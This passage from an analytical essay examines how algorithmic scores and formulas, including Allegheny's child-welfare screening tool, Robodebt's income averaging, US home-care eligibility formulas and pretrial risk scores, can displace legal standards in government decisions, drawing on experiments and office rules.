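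Courts remove a child within two years in 35 out of 100 cases among families with records like Daniel's, and in 2 out of 100 among families like Mia's. Daniel's referral scores 18 and Mia's scores 2, and both estimates are correct.

Wearing a dirty shirt for three days would not be neglect under most legal definitions, while a broken arm would clearly be abuse if an adult inflicted it. The legal standard therefore supports investigating Mia's case and dismissing Daniel's, but the scores support the opposite.

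A defender of the tool can fairly say that history matters. If several of the eleven earlier referrals described Daniel going without food or clean clothes, the shirt may be part of a pattern of neglect, and a high score might usefully prompt the screener to open the file and find it. But the reason for investigating would then be the pattern, which the screener can describe and a supervisor can check. The father's time in jail would not be part of that reason, even if it had raised the score.

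Mia's score is less useful because it doesn't take into account how she broke her arm. The 2 per cent figure is an average over families without records, most of whom the county hears about for minor reasons. Bayes' rule shows how much the nurse's report should change that figure. A 2 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 49. If injuries like Mia's are 40 times as common in referrals that end in removal as in those that don't, the odds become 40 to 49, or a chance of about 45 per cent. Mia's risk would then be higher than Daniel's even for removal, the outcome the tool predicts.

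Developers could fix that part of the problem by adding the allegation to the model. To find what problems would remain, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment devised by Chouldechova and colleagues in which one imagines a model that predicts its target perfectly. Suppose the model correctly predicts that a court will remove Daniel in fourteen months, after his mother relapses, and that no court will remove Mia, because her mother will make the stepfather leave. Daniel still gets the high score and Mia the low one. But the county has a duty to find out what happened to Mia's arm, and the shirt is still no evidence of neglect.

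The oracle's forecast might be a reason to offer Daniel's mother help now. That is a separate decision, and a forecast of removal is a weak guide to it because it doesn't show whether help would work. Wang and colleagues give the example of two students who are both likely to drop out of school, one because of failing grades and the other because of a planned move to another city. Tutoring could help only the first. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) later extended this point, arguing that many systems designed to make predictions work in practice as policy interventions. If so, an agency needs to know how screeners' use of the score affects families, as well as how well the score predicts removal.

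### Averaged incomes in Australia

A calculation can fail to apply the legal test even when the test is a fixed rule and the calculation predicts nothing. Australia's Robodebt scheme did so with simple division. Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depended on their actual income in each fortnight, so that people got help when they earned little. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), from 2015 the Department of Human Services compared those totals with the income that recipients had declared and asked them to explain any discrepancy. If they didn't reply, or just confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as their income.

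A hypothetical recipient is unemployed for 13 fortnights, then earns $2,000 in each of the next 13. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. The recipient correctly declares no income while unemployed, receives the full $500 each time and claims nothing after starting work, so they owe nothing. But averaging spreads the $26,000 over 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. On that income the benefit would be only $100, so the system calculates an overpayment of $400 for each of the 13 unemployed fortnights and bills the recipient $5,200. The annual total and the arithmetic are correct, but the system uses average income as a proxy for fortnightly income, which works only if earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher, says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that experts had long known earnings often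 weren't steady.

The department had compared the same two sources for years, but had treated a mismatch as a reason to look further. Each year officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, a mismatch counted as proof of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it, sometimes with payslips five years old. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those the online system had dealt with. At the end of 2020 the government settled a class action that involved repaying more than $720 million on about 430,000 debts, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal.

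Ministers approved the scheme, but only Parliament could change the Act, and it never did. In 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated, falsely, that the way of assessing income would not change. Average income became the working test for hundreds of thousands of debts, although nobody entitled to set the test had chosen it.

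Britain's Universal Credit had nearly the opposite flaw. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report that the system counted whatever wages arrived within a month-long window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. The developers could have caught this with a reliability check, by moving the start of the window and seeing whether the result changed. That check would have been less useful for Robodebt, because dividing an annual total by 26 produces the same wrong figure every time.

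### Home-care formulas in the United States

Robodebt averaged one person's income over time, while the Arkansas home-care algorithm treated similar people alike. Until 2016, nurses used their own judgement to set each person's hours. The state then switched to a formula called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), which sorts people into groups that tend to use similar amounts of care, and assigned hours to each group. Osman, Paul and Weil (2025) write in *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* that the change cut hours for nearly half of the people on the programme.

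A cut of that size doesn't prove that the formula was wrong, since the nurses might have been too generous. The difficulty is that a group's average may not match what one of its members needs. Say that three people need 15, 25 and 41 hours of care a week. Their average is 27, and a state that gave each of them 27 hours would get the group's total right but leave the third person 14 hours short. If the standard is what each person needs, somebody has to be able to notice the difference and correct it.

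Medicaid also requires states to decide who qualifies for home care at all. Under the federal test, a person must need a level of care otherwise available only in an institution such as a nursing home, but each state defines that level itself. *Calculated Need*, a 2025 report by Osman, Paul and Weil for the US non-profit Upturn, applied the formulas of four states and Washington, DC, to one real person's assessment. The person had had a stroke and was living with heart failure, diabetes, incontinence and severe pain. They needed some help with washing and dressing and a lot with housework. They had received home care in Missouri for years before a new formula made them ineligible.

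| Jurisdiction | Result of the formula | Requirement | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 87.5 points | 50 points | Yes |
| Nebraska | Matches one profile of need | Any of four profiles | Yes |
| Missouri | 9 points | 18 points | No |
| Washington, DC | 7 points | 9 points | No |
| New Jersey | Matches no profile | Any of three profiles | No |

All five use the same assessment, which has more than 250 questions. New Jersey's formula counts only 12 of the answers, while Nebraska's counts more than 70. None of the five takes account of help with housework, one of this person's main needs.

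The comparison shows that the five results don't come from a single measurement of need. It doesn't show that any state broke its own rules, because federal law leaves the definition to the states. Comparing a state's formula with the state's own written standard gives stronger evidence of displacement. Missouri's regulations allow an assessor to count help with stairs as a mobility need, but the assessment question used in the home-care formula excludes stairs. The regulations also give points for the therapy a person is supposed to receive each week. The formula instead counts the sessions they had in the past seven days, so someone who missed a week could get 0 points instead of 3.

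Nebraska's regulations used to count hair washing as part of bathing. The assessment question leaves out the hair and the back. The state removed hair from its regulations, which it had the authority to do, but kept the words "bathing each part of the body". So a person who cannot wash their own back needs help under the regulation but not under the formula. Osman and colleagues point out that changing a regulation requires public notice and a chance to comment, while writing the formula that implements it does not.

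Missouri also shows how cut-offs are chosen. An outside audit found that the first draft of its new formula would have disqualified as many as 66 per cent of the people then receiving care. A later draft would have disqualified 19 per cent, and the state estimated 8 to 9 per cent for the final version, which it had fully introduced by October 2024. Osman and colleagues take this as proof that the formula was meant to control how many people received care. They campaign for universal home care and believe that no formula of this kind can be good, so they had reason to read the revisions that way. But a careful agency should also revise a draft after a bad test result. Still, the tests Osman and colleagues describe counted how many people would lose care, and a formula can produce an acceptable total while refusing care to the wrong people.

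Outsiders could find the problem only because Missouri had published its draft, which few states do. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australian departments make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine.

### When a proxy is better than judgement

Supporters of scoring can accept much of this and still argue that the alternative is worse. Officials also rely on proxies, such as a parent's manner on the phone, and nobody can inspect or test these, whereas a target variable is at least explicit. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge a long line of research in which statistical risk assessments predicted outcomes better than experts did. Wang and colleagues, who are much more hostile to these tools, agree that human judgement is noisy, costly and often biased.

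Allegheny's summary includes a California study that compared the 7 per cent of children whom a predictive model rated most at risk with an equally large group whom a standard assessment form rated most at risk. Of the model's group, 74.9 per cent later entered foster care, against 50.3 per cent of the form's group. The model's group also had more confirmed allegations of abuse, 33.0 per cent against 12.8 per cent. These results help to answer the worry about proxies, because a model that identifies children with several kinds of bad outcome is probably detecting something real. The evidence would be stronger if the outcomes were less closely connected. Child welfare agencies investigate, confirm allegations and seek removals, so an agency that watched some families more closely would tend to record more of all three. A hospital's record of a child's injuries would be a more independent check.

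The county also reports that before it had the tool, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Many of these decisions may well have been mistakes, since the county's screeners make more than 80 decisions a day and could not efficiently read all the available records. But "risk" here means the predicted chance of removal. On that measure, investigating Mia's broken arm and dismissing Daniel's dirty shirt both count as errors. The figures show that screeners often disagreed with the model, but we can't tell from them how often screeners misapplied the law.

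The accuracy argument succeeds when the law requires a forecast and the records contain the outcome being forecast. A judge may have to estimate whether a defendant will return to court, and courts record missed hearings. A tool that predicts missed hearings better than the judge does improves that part of the decision, provided the judge still weighs the rest of the legal test. The argument is weaker for reoffending, because arrest records include people who did nothing and leave out crimes that never led to an arrest. The gain in accuracy also needs checking for each tool. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which COMPAS, using 137 pieces of information about each defendant, did no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple formula using two pieces of information nearly matched it.

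Consistency is valuable only if the measure is valid. The five home-care formulas share an assessment that mainly covers the previous three days. If someone's pain flares up every fortnight, two assessors could visit between flare-ups and agree, wrongly, that the person needs no help.

Wang and colleagues conclude that governments should presume predictive tools of this kind illegitimate until their developers justify them. That may be too strict for a tool that forecasts missed hearings and leaves everything else to a judge. The burden seems reasonable for a tool like Allegheny's, because the agency and its developers chose what it predicts and are best placed to show that this matches the legal standard. They could ask experienced screeners to apply the legal definition of neglect to a sample of old reports without seeing the scores, and count how many of the high-scoring reports met it.

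## How seeing a score changes the weight given to risk

A score can displace a standard even when it accurately measures a factor the law makes relevant, if officials who see it start to give that factor more weight than before. Green and Chen (2021) tested this most directly, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. Their participants were members of the public making simulated decisions online, so the results are evidence about human judgement in general and only indirectly about judges or caseworkers.

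### Separating the estimate from the decision

Green and Chen divide a decision into two steps. An official first estimates a risk, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, and then decides what to do by weighing that risk against other things, such as the defendant's liberty. Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score improves the estimate without changing how the official weighs the risk.

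Comparing decisions made with and without a score cannot test this assumption. As in the invented detention case, an official may detain someone because the score raised their estimate of the risk or because it led them to give risk more weight. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how risky the official believed each defendant to be, which courts don't record.

Asking decision-makers to estimate risk would draw their attention to it, even if they saw no score, and so could produce the effect the researchers were looking for. Green and Chen therefore had some participants estimate risk while others made decisions about the same people. They used the average estimate for each person as a proxy for what the decision-makers believed about that person's risk.

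The researchers recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed responses from the 2,140 who finished and passed comprehension and attention checks. Of these, 1,040 considered defendants awaiting trial and 1,100 considered applications for government home improvement loans. Both settings involve a trade-off. Detention prevents missed hearings and new crimes, but it takes away a person's liberty and perhaps their job. Refusing loans to people who may default protects public money, but the loans exist to help people on low incomes who cannot borrow affordably from a bank.

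In each setting, half the participants saw a score and half did not. Within each half, a quarter estimated the risk for 40 people and the rest made yes-or-no decisions about 30. The cases came from a pool of 300 real defendants or a pool of 300 real borrowers. The score was a percentage, in steps of ten, with no recommendation. A tutorial explained the competing considerations, and participants could use the score however they liked.

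### The equation and its results

For each setting, the researchers fitted this equation:

log-odds of a negative decision = a + b × risk + c × shown + d × risk × shown

A negative decision means detaining the defendant or refusing the loan. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of that decision to the chance of the opposite one, so a higher number means the negative decision is more likely. "Risk" is the average risk estimate for that person, in units of ten percentage points, from participants in the same condition. "Shown" is 1 if the decision-maker saw the score and 0 if not. The full model also allowed for differences between participants, between cases and between early and late decisions.

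The coefficient a represents how inclined people without a score are to decide against someone they believe poses no risk, and b represents how quickly that inclination grows as perceived risk rises. If the score changes only people's estimates, c and d should both be zero, because someone who believes the risk is 40 per cent would act the same way however they reached that belief. A positive c, with d at zero, would mean people who see the score are harsher at every level of perceived risk. A positive d would mean each extra point of perceived risk counts for more among people who see the score.

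| Coefficient | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| a (starting point without the score) | −2.74 | −4.15 |
| b (effect of risk without the score) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| c (shift when people see the score) | −1.14 | +0.74 |
| d (extra effect of risk when people see the score) | +0.27 | +0.05 (not significant) |

For a defendant with a perceived risk of 30 per cent, the equation gives −2.74 + 0.60 × 3 = −0.94 without the score, or a 28 per cent chance of detention. With the score, it gives −3.88 + 0.87 × 3 = −1.27, or 22 per cent. The same calculation for other levels of risk gives the following chances of a negative decision.

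| Perceived risk | Detention, no score | Detention, score | Loan refusal, no score | Loan refusal, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| 50% | 56% | 61% | 24% | 46% |
| 70% | 81% | 90% | 51% | 75% |

In the pretrial setting, people who saw the score responded more strongly to risk. They were more lenient towards defendants whose risk they put below about 42 per cent and harsher towards those they put above it. In the loan setting, people who saw the score were more reluctant to lend at every level of risk, and their odds of refusing a loan roughly doubled.

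In the loan case, seeing the score cut participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent, closer to the 15.3 per cent of these borrowers who did default. Yet participants did not approve more loans, and the refusal rate went from 22.1 to 23.1 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

### What the headline figures compare

According to the paper's abstract, the consequences were a 1.9 per cent increase in racial disparity in detention and an 8.3 per cent reduction in government aid. Both figures are differences in percentage points and come from simulations. Green and Chen applied models of their participants' behaviour to more than 4,000 other defendants and a similar number of other borrowers. They then compared the results when the score changed both the estimates of risk and the weight given to risk with the results when it changed only the estimates.

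If the score had changed only the estimates of risk, the detention rate for Black defendants would have been 5.6 points higher than the rate for white defendants. The score also changed the weight given to risk, which widened the gap by about a third, to 7.5 points. This second change reduced detention for both groups, by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants. The gap widened because Black defendants in the data had higher recorded rates of rearrest and missed hearings, so a sharper response to risk benefited fewer of them. Whether someone welcomes the change may depend on whether they care more about reducing detention or about equal treatment.

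In the loan simulation, the refusal rate was 22.2 per cent without a score and 23.2 per cent with one. If the score had changed only the estimates of risk, and not the weight given to risk, the refusal rate would have fallen to 14.9 per cent. The change in weighing therefore raised the refusal rate by 8.3 percentage points and reduced the number of loans by roughly a tenth. Most of those lost loans were ones that better estimates should have added, since introducing the score raised the refusal rate by only one point overall.

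The pretrial result fits the definition of criteria displacement better than the loan result does. In the pretrial cases, participants who saw a score responded more sharply to risk, so risk had more influence on their decisions. In the loan cases, they refused more applications at every level of risk. They could have been giving less weight to helping people on low incomes, but they could also have become stricter while applying the same criteria, which would not be displacement. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the profiles did not vary the competing considerations. For example, the pretrial profiles listed a defendant's age, alleged offence and past arrests, but not whether the defendant had a child to look after, so the experiment could not show whether seeing a score led participants to give less weight to childcare.

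### Whether participants noticed

After making their decisions, participants divided 100 points among four considerations to show how much a judge or loan officer should value each. In the pretrial setting, those who had seen the score gave an average of 29.9 points to incapacitation (preventing crime by locking people up). Those who had not seen it gave 30.9, and the difference was not significant. The loan groups' answers were similarly close. Participants who had seen the score expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk, although they had been more attentive to risk in their own decisions.

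Green and Chen conclude that participants did not seem to recognise how the score had affected their decisions. That goes a little too far, since each participant worked either with a score or without one and so had no earlier habits to compare with those decisions. But the priorities they stated poorly reflected how they decided. If judges are similar, that is a further reason to doubt assurances like the one in *Loomis*.

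### Objections to the experiment

The hardest objection is that the risk estimates may not reflect what decision-makers believed. People who estimated risk may have attended more closely to the score than people who made decisions, because they could earn a bonus of up to $1 for accuracy, while decision-makers received a flat $3. If the score influenced decision-makers less than the equation assumes, they believed the loan applicants were riskier than the estimates imply, and they were less cautious than they appear.

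Green and Chen reply that the score lowered the estimated risk for 92.3 per cent of loan applicants, but almost half of these applicants became more likely to be refused. They argue that differing beliefs could explain this only if the same score had pushed the two groups of participants in opposite directions, which is implausible.

This reply is weaker than it looks. Each applicant received only about 40 decisions with the score and 40 without, so chance alone would often move an applicant's refusal rate by several points. If decision-makers had ignored the score, about half the applicants would have ended up with a higher refusal rate and half with a lower one, and the overall rate would hardly have changed. The loan results look much like this. The applicants whose estimated risk fell most also tended to do better in the decisions, so decision-makers did not ignore the score entirely,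 but partial attention could account for much of the effect. Partial attention would not be unusual, since in another laboratory experiment, described in *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7 per cent of cases.

Partial attention could also exaggerate the pretrial result. Participants without a score estimated that a defendant who had missed a hearing was about 28 points riskier than an otherwise similar defendant who hadn't. Among those with a score, the gap was about 20 points. If decision-makers shown a score still saw a 28-point gap and acted on it, the equation would treat their decisions as responses to a 20-point gap, making them look more sensitive to risk than they were.

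Another explanation is that the score made people surer of their estimates without making them care more about risk. Someone who is confident that one defendant is safe and another is dangerous will treat the two more differently, as participants did in the pretrial results. Green and Chen asked participants how confident they were and found no significant difference. They also note that confidence cannot explain the loan results, since being more certain that an applicant will repay is no reason to refuse the loan. They add that greater confidence would still make risk a stronger influence on pretrial decisions. That is true, but the cause matters legally, because a judge who used to discount a vague hunch about danger and now acts on a sound estimate may be applying the standard better than before.

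The results may not apply to officials. The participants were Mechanical Turk workers who spent about 19 minutes on the whole experiment and decided no real cases. Judges have training and a professional identity, and some of them resist tools that seem to replace or monitor them. Green and Chen accept this limitation but respond that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as other people, and that experiments with the public can reveal a problem before an agency uses a tool on anyone. They recommend following such experiments with tests on professionals and then with studies of real use. Under that plan, their own results justify a proper test with judges but are a poor basis for predicting how much a score would change judges' decisions.

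The measured behaviour was at least stable. In trials five months apart, with different participants but the same 100 defendants, the detention rates for individual defendants had a correlation of 0.97.

### Sentencing experiments with students and judges

Two earlier experiments suggested the same conclusion but compared only decisions. Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, asked 83 law students to sentence two fictional thieves who had each stolen jewellery worth $100,000. Robert was a married executive who had stolen from his employer's shops over time and replaced the jewels with fakes. William was an unemployed 21-year-old who had grabbed the jewellery from an open display case. Students who cared most about blame had grounds to punish Robert more, because he had planned his crime and deceived customers, while those who cared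 most about future crime would probably punish William more.

All the students read the same facts, but 40 of them also saw risk ratings, which were low for Robert and moderate to high for William. Of the 43 students who didn't see the ratings, 17 gave Robert the longer sentence, 13 gave it to William and 13 treated the men equally. Of the 40 who did, 8 gave Robert the longer sentence and 23 gave it to William. Compared with the students who didn't see the ratings, those who did gave William about 20 more months relative to Robert.

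Starr took this as a sign that at least some students had given more weight to future crime. That may be right, but the students might also have concluded from the ratings that William was more dangerous than they had assumed. The experiment did not measure how risky they thought either man was.

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, gave each of 340 judges one of four versions of a drug case and asked them to choose between probation, jail and prison. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included risk information. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, which quotes the article at length, gives the probability that a judge would choose jail or prison.

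| Defendant | No risk information | Risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

Without risk information, judges were more lenient towards the poor defendant, perhaps because they saw hardship as a partial excuse. When they were given the same risk information about both defendants, they were more lenient towards the affluent one. Skeem and colleagues suggest that the information prompted judges to think about future crime, so that they no longer treated poverty as a reason to blame the defendant less, but as a reason to expect another offence and therefore to be more severe.

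Again, though, the judges may have changed their beliefs about the risk rather than the weight they gave it. The researchers suggest that stereotypes could have led judges to read the same score as a sign of much higher risk when the defendant was poor. They also chose a case in which either probation or incarceration was reasonable, and warn that the effect is probably weaker in real courtrooms, where judges have fuller files and meet the people involved. The experiment is still important because it shows that a score can substantially change the simulated sentences of experienced judges, not just those of the public.

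### Why a number might carry extra weight

Psychology offers several explanations, which would call for different remedies. One is salience, meaning how much something stands out. A risk score at the top of a screen may stay in an official's mind while the defendant's job, on page six of the file, does not. Starr suggested that a score might also remind judges that the state expects them to consider risk. If salience is the cause, an agency could display other considerations just as prominently. The experiments above are consistent with this explanation, but none tested it by comparing a screen that shows only risk with one that also shows hardship.

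The way a score is framed may also affect the weight given to risk. A 30 per cent chance of missing court is also a 70 per cent chance of attending, yet risk scores nearly always describe the bad outcome. Green and Chen cite research in which people, including judges, tried harder to avoid losses when a choice was framed around them. They did not test this explanation themselves, which would have required showing some participants the chance of success.

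A related theory treats the score as a reference point. In the model that McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) propose in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a mistake feels worse to someone who made it against the system's advice. The reason might be an aversion to losses or a fear of blame. The effect is easy to add to the cut-off formula for investigating a report of neglect, p > N / (M + N), with M now the harm of releasing someone who goes on to offend and N the harm of a needless detention. With M at 4 and N at 1, the cut-off is again 20 per cent. Let D be the extra personal cost of a mistake made against advice. When the system recommends detention, the judge detains if

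p > N / (M + N + D)

When the system recommends release, D is added to the cost of a needless detention instead, and the judge detains if

p > (N + D) / (M + N + D)

When D is 1, the cut-off falls to about 17 per cent after advice to detain and rises to about 33 per cent after advice to release. A judge who puts the risk at 25 per cent, having already taken account of any information in the advice, would then detain or release the same defendant depending on what the advice was.

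Officials may read a high score as advice to detain even if nobody has labelled it that way. This theory could therefore explain the pretrial pattern in Green and Chen's experiment, in which the score made people harsher at high risk and more lenient at low risk. It explains the loan results less well, because participants became more cautious even about applicants who seemed safe. Using a mathematical model that they did not test on people, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a system could sometimes do better by withholding its score when it is least certain, so that officials rely on their own information in borderline cases.

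Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), the psychologists Englich, Mussweiler and Strack reported that legal professionals proposed longer sentences after rolling a high number on loaded dice than after rolling a low one. A score could likewise pull an official's estimate of risk towards it, but that would not by itself explain a change in the weight the official gives to risk. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants' estimates moved towards the score, but the score was also useful information, and using it made their estimates more accurate. To isolate anchoring, the researchers would have had to show some participants a number they knew to be meaningless.

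Attribute substitution, which accounting researchers use to explain surrogation, would displace the standard most completely, because an official would consider only whether the score was high. None of the experiments on risk scores tested for this, since a test would need cases with the same score but very different hardship. An official who had fully substituted the score for the standard would treat those cases alike.

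### Evidence from professionals since 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated the two-by-two experiment with judges, caseworkers or benefits officials. The closest recent evidence isolates a different part of the process. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in only some cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even when the algorithm's predictions did not, so better information about risk cannot account for the difference. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases.

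Albright argues that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. This supports the idea behind McLaughlin and Spiess's model, that advice changes what officials are willing to do as well as what they believe. It also shows that advice need not make officials harsher. But the judges were reacting to a recommendation, whereas Green and Chen's participants saw only a number.

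A broader review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. This is evidence against any large overall effect, but it is weaker evidence that judges weigh considerations as they did before, because a change in how risky they think people are can offset a change in how much weight they give to risk. Green and Chen interpret the loan results this way. On their reading, participants thought applicants were much safer but also became much more cautious, so they refused about as many as before.

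A score's effect on decisions is ambiguous in the same way. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo report in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* that child-protection supervisors who saw a score changed their decisions mainly for children at the highest predicted risk. This would happen if the score improved their estimates of risk or if it made them give risk more weight.

A test with professionals would need to record both their beliefs about risk and their decisions. McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues, in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, designed such an experiment for judges and probation officers in juvenile cases. They expected the officials' own estimates of reoffending to explain much of the link between a young person's risk label and a decision to confine them. If the label also affected decisions in ways those estimates did not explain, it might be changing how much weight officials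 gave to risk. With this design, researchers don't have to infer one person's beliefs from another's, but asking officials to estimate risk may itself make them give it more weight. Researchers could measure that effect by asking only half of the officials for an estimate and comparing the two halves' decisions.

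## How workplace rules turn advice into the working standard

An official may understand the legal test, weigh a case correctly and still follow a score they disagree with, because their office makes disagreeing harder than agreeing. Experiments with simulated decisions mostly don't capture this effect, since participants have no manager, backlog or risk of later blame. Officials usually remain formally free to decide. Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes its hotline score as "designed to support, not replace, professional judgment". Whether that holds in practice depends on everyday rules about forms, defaults, reviews and targets.

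### Allegheny's high-risk protocol

Pennsylvania law requires Allegheny County to investigate every report of physical or sexual abuse. For other reports, including those about neglect, truancy and parents' drug use, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. From 2016, the county's screening software marked the highest-scoring of these reports as "mandatory" screen-ins, meaning that the county should investigate. The label was misleading because supervisors could override it. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that the flag only made investigation the default.

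The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes the two protocols in the new version of the tool, which the county introduced in November 2018.

| Report | Default | To decide otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score above 17, and at least one child under 16 | Investigate | The supervisor overrides the default and documents why |
| Highest score below 11, and every child 12 or older | Do not investigate | The supervisor overrides the default |
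| Any other report | None | No extra step |

The screen shows the highest score of any child in the report. A 17-year-old who scores 19 would not trigger the high-risk protocol alone, but would if the report also included a five-year-old sibling who scored 6.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied how staff worked under these rules. They spent about 37 hours in the office observing and interviewing 13 call screeners and supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions.

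Staff often had good grounds for disagreeing with a score. In one case, they thought the score was high mainly because the record included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so they overrode it. In another, the score was low, but they chose to investigate because of worrying details about a visiting relative. Most said the tool played a fairly minor part in their decisions.

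Staff also knew that managers were tracking how often they overrode the high-risk protocol, because they had attended or heard about monthly meetings where an internal analytics team discussed it. They did not know of any acceptable rate, but felt that they had exceeded an unspoken limit in some months. One participant described helping a screener with a report that had a high score but a low-risk allegation, and explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some staff said that they sometimes agreed with the score against their own best judgement. They still distinguished the score from the standard and thought about the allegation, but the score displaced the standard because they expected to have to justify disagreeing with the score.

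The pressure seems to have extended beyond the protocol. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation, but the researchers then watched the same screener switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one after seeing a high score. The score was too low to trigger the protocol, yet the screener explained, "I have to recommend it". A high score can be a legitimate reason to reconsider, but this screener described an obligation that no rule imposed.

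Interviews with 13 people in one office can't show how often this happened. Staff may also have misjudged what managers wanted, but the county's own account supports them. In 2019 the county wrote that it documented and reviewed overrides and was considering a "stronger approach" to get more agreement with very high and very low scores.

### The cost of giving reasons

Supervisors have to write an explanation only when they override the high-risk protocol. The tool's designers intended this extra step to make supervisors stop and think. The staff Kawakami and colleagues interviewed found it tedious and doubted anyone used what they wrote. Some had received replies explaining why the score was right, found them dismissive, and stopped sending feedback. Staff believed they now disagreed with the tool less often than before.

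Paperwork can shift the cut-off for investigating a report, p > N / (M + N), where M is again the harm of missing a child in danger and N that of a needless investigation. Let K be what an override costs the supervisor in time and worry, on the same scale. The supervisor pays K for every override, including the correct ones, so investigating becomes the easier choice when

p > (N − K) / (M + N)

With M at 4, N at 1 and no paperwork, the cut-off for investigating is a 20 per cent risk. It falls to 10 per cent if K is 0.5, and if K is 1, the supervisor investigates however small the risk. The supervisor's estimate of the danger and view of the two harms are the same in all three cases.

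The distortion arises because supervisors have to give reasons for only one of the two choices. If they had to give reasons for either choice, K would apply to both and the cut-off would return to 20 per cent. Allegheny received 11,751 discretionary reports in 2017, so five extra minutes on each would take about 980 hours a year. An agency without that much staff time could limit the requirement to reports with extreme scores, where the defaults apply.

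An agency can also let officials accept or ignore advice without explaining their choice, as Virginia did with its judges. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), judges there had to give written reasons only for a sentence outside the range in the state's guidelines. When a defendant had a low risk score, a ticked box recommended an alternative punishment. The state widened the range to include that punishment, so judges did not have to explain either choice.

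Written reasons may also be less informative than managers hope. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* warns that officials can use them to rationalise decisions they have already made. It cites Lerner and Tetlock (1999), who distinguished people who expect to justify a decision to an audience whose views they don't know from people who are asked to justify it only afterwards. Allegheny's supervisors know in advance that they must explain an override, which should help. But they also believe they know which answer the reviewers prefer, and that gives them a reason to choose it.

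A deadline can create a similar imbalance. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next action for officials to consider in a case. The department told the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, that the wider programme gives staff more time for casework by saving them from searching for the next record or action. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the tool, reports that officials have less time to change their decision after accepting a recommendation than after rejecting one. The group reasonably asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from approving whatever the tool recommends, but the difference in deadlines is not evidence that they do so. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed in August 2025, asks the regulator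 to examine IPIC and a second tool, for reviewing electronic monitoring.

### Options that the software leaves out

A default makes one result easier to reach, but an agency can also remove a result from the options a tool can recommend. Eli Talbert writes in Tech Policy Press that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed the tool it uses to recommend whether to detain someone, so that the tool could no longer recommend release. One study estimated that the change halved the number of releases. An officer who favoured release would no longer have had a recommendation to support that decision. The agency made the change by reconfiguring software, without issuing a formal rule that the public could comment on.

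Required fields can restrict how officials reason even when they remain free to reach any result. US disability examiners must make initial decisions using eCAT, a program that takes them through a five-step legal test. They fill in its fields, and the program produces a standardised explanation, which becomes the agency's official account of the decision and a key part of what judges see on appeal. An examiner's legally sound argument that fits none of the fields may never reach the judge, who can't tell whether the examiner rejected it or had nowhere to record it.

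Talbert's main example is weaker than the general argument. Version 9.0 of the Social Security Administration's eCAT software blocked examiners from using Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. Talbert presents this as a change in how the legal standard works, without an amendment to the regulation. But by his account, the agency wanted to stop examiners from using the rule inadvertently. If the regulation never allowed the blocked use, the software was enforcing the standard. Checking this requires comparing the blocked step with the regulation, which people outside the agency can do only if the agency announces such changes.

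### Targets for agreement and for savings

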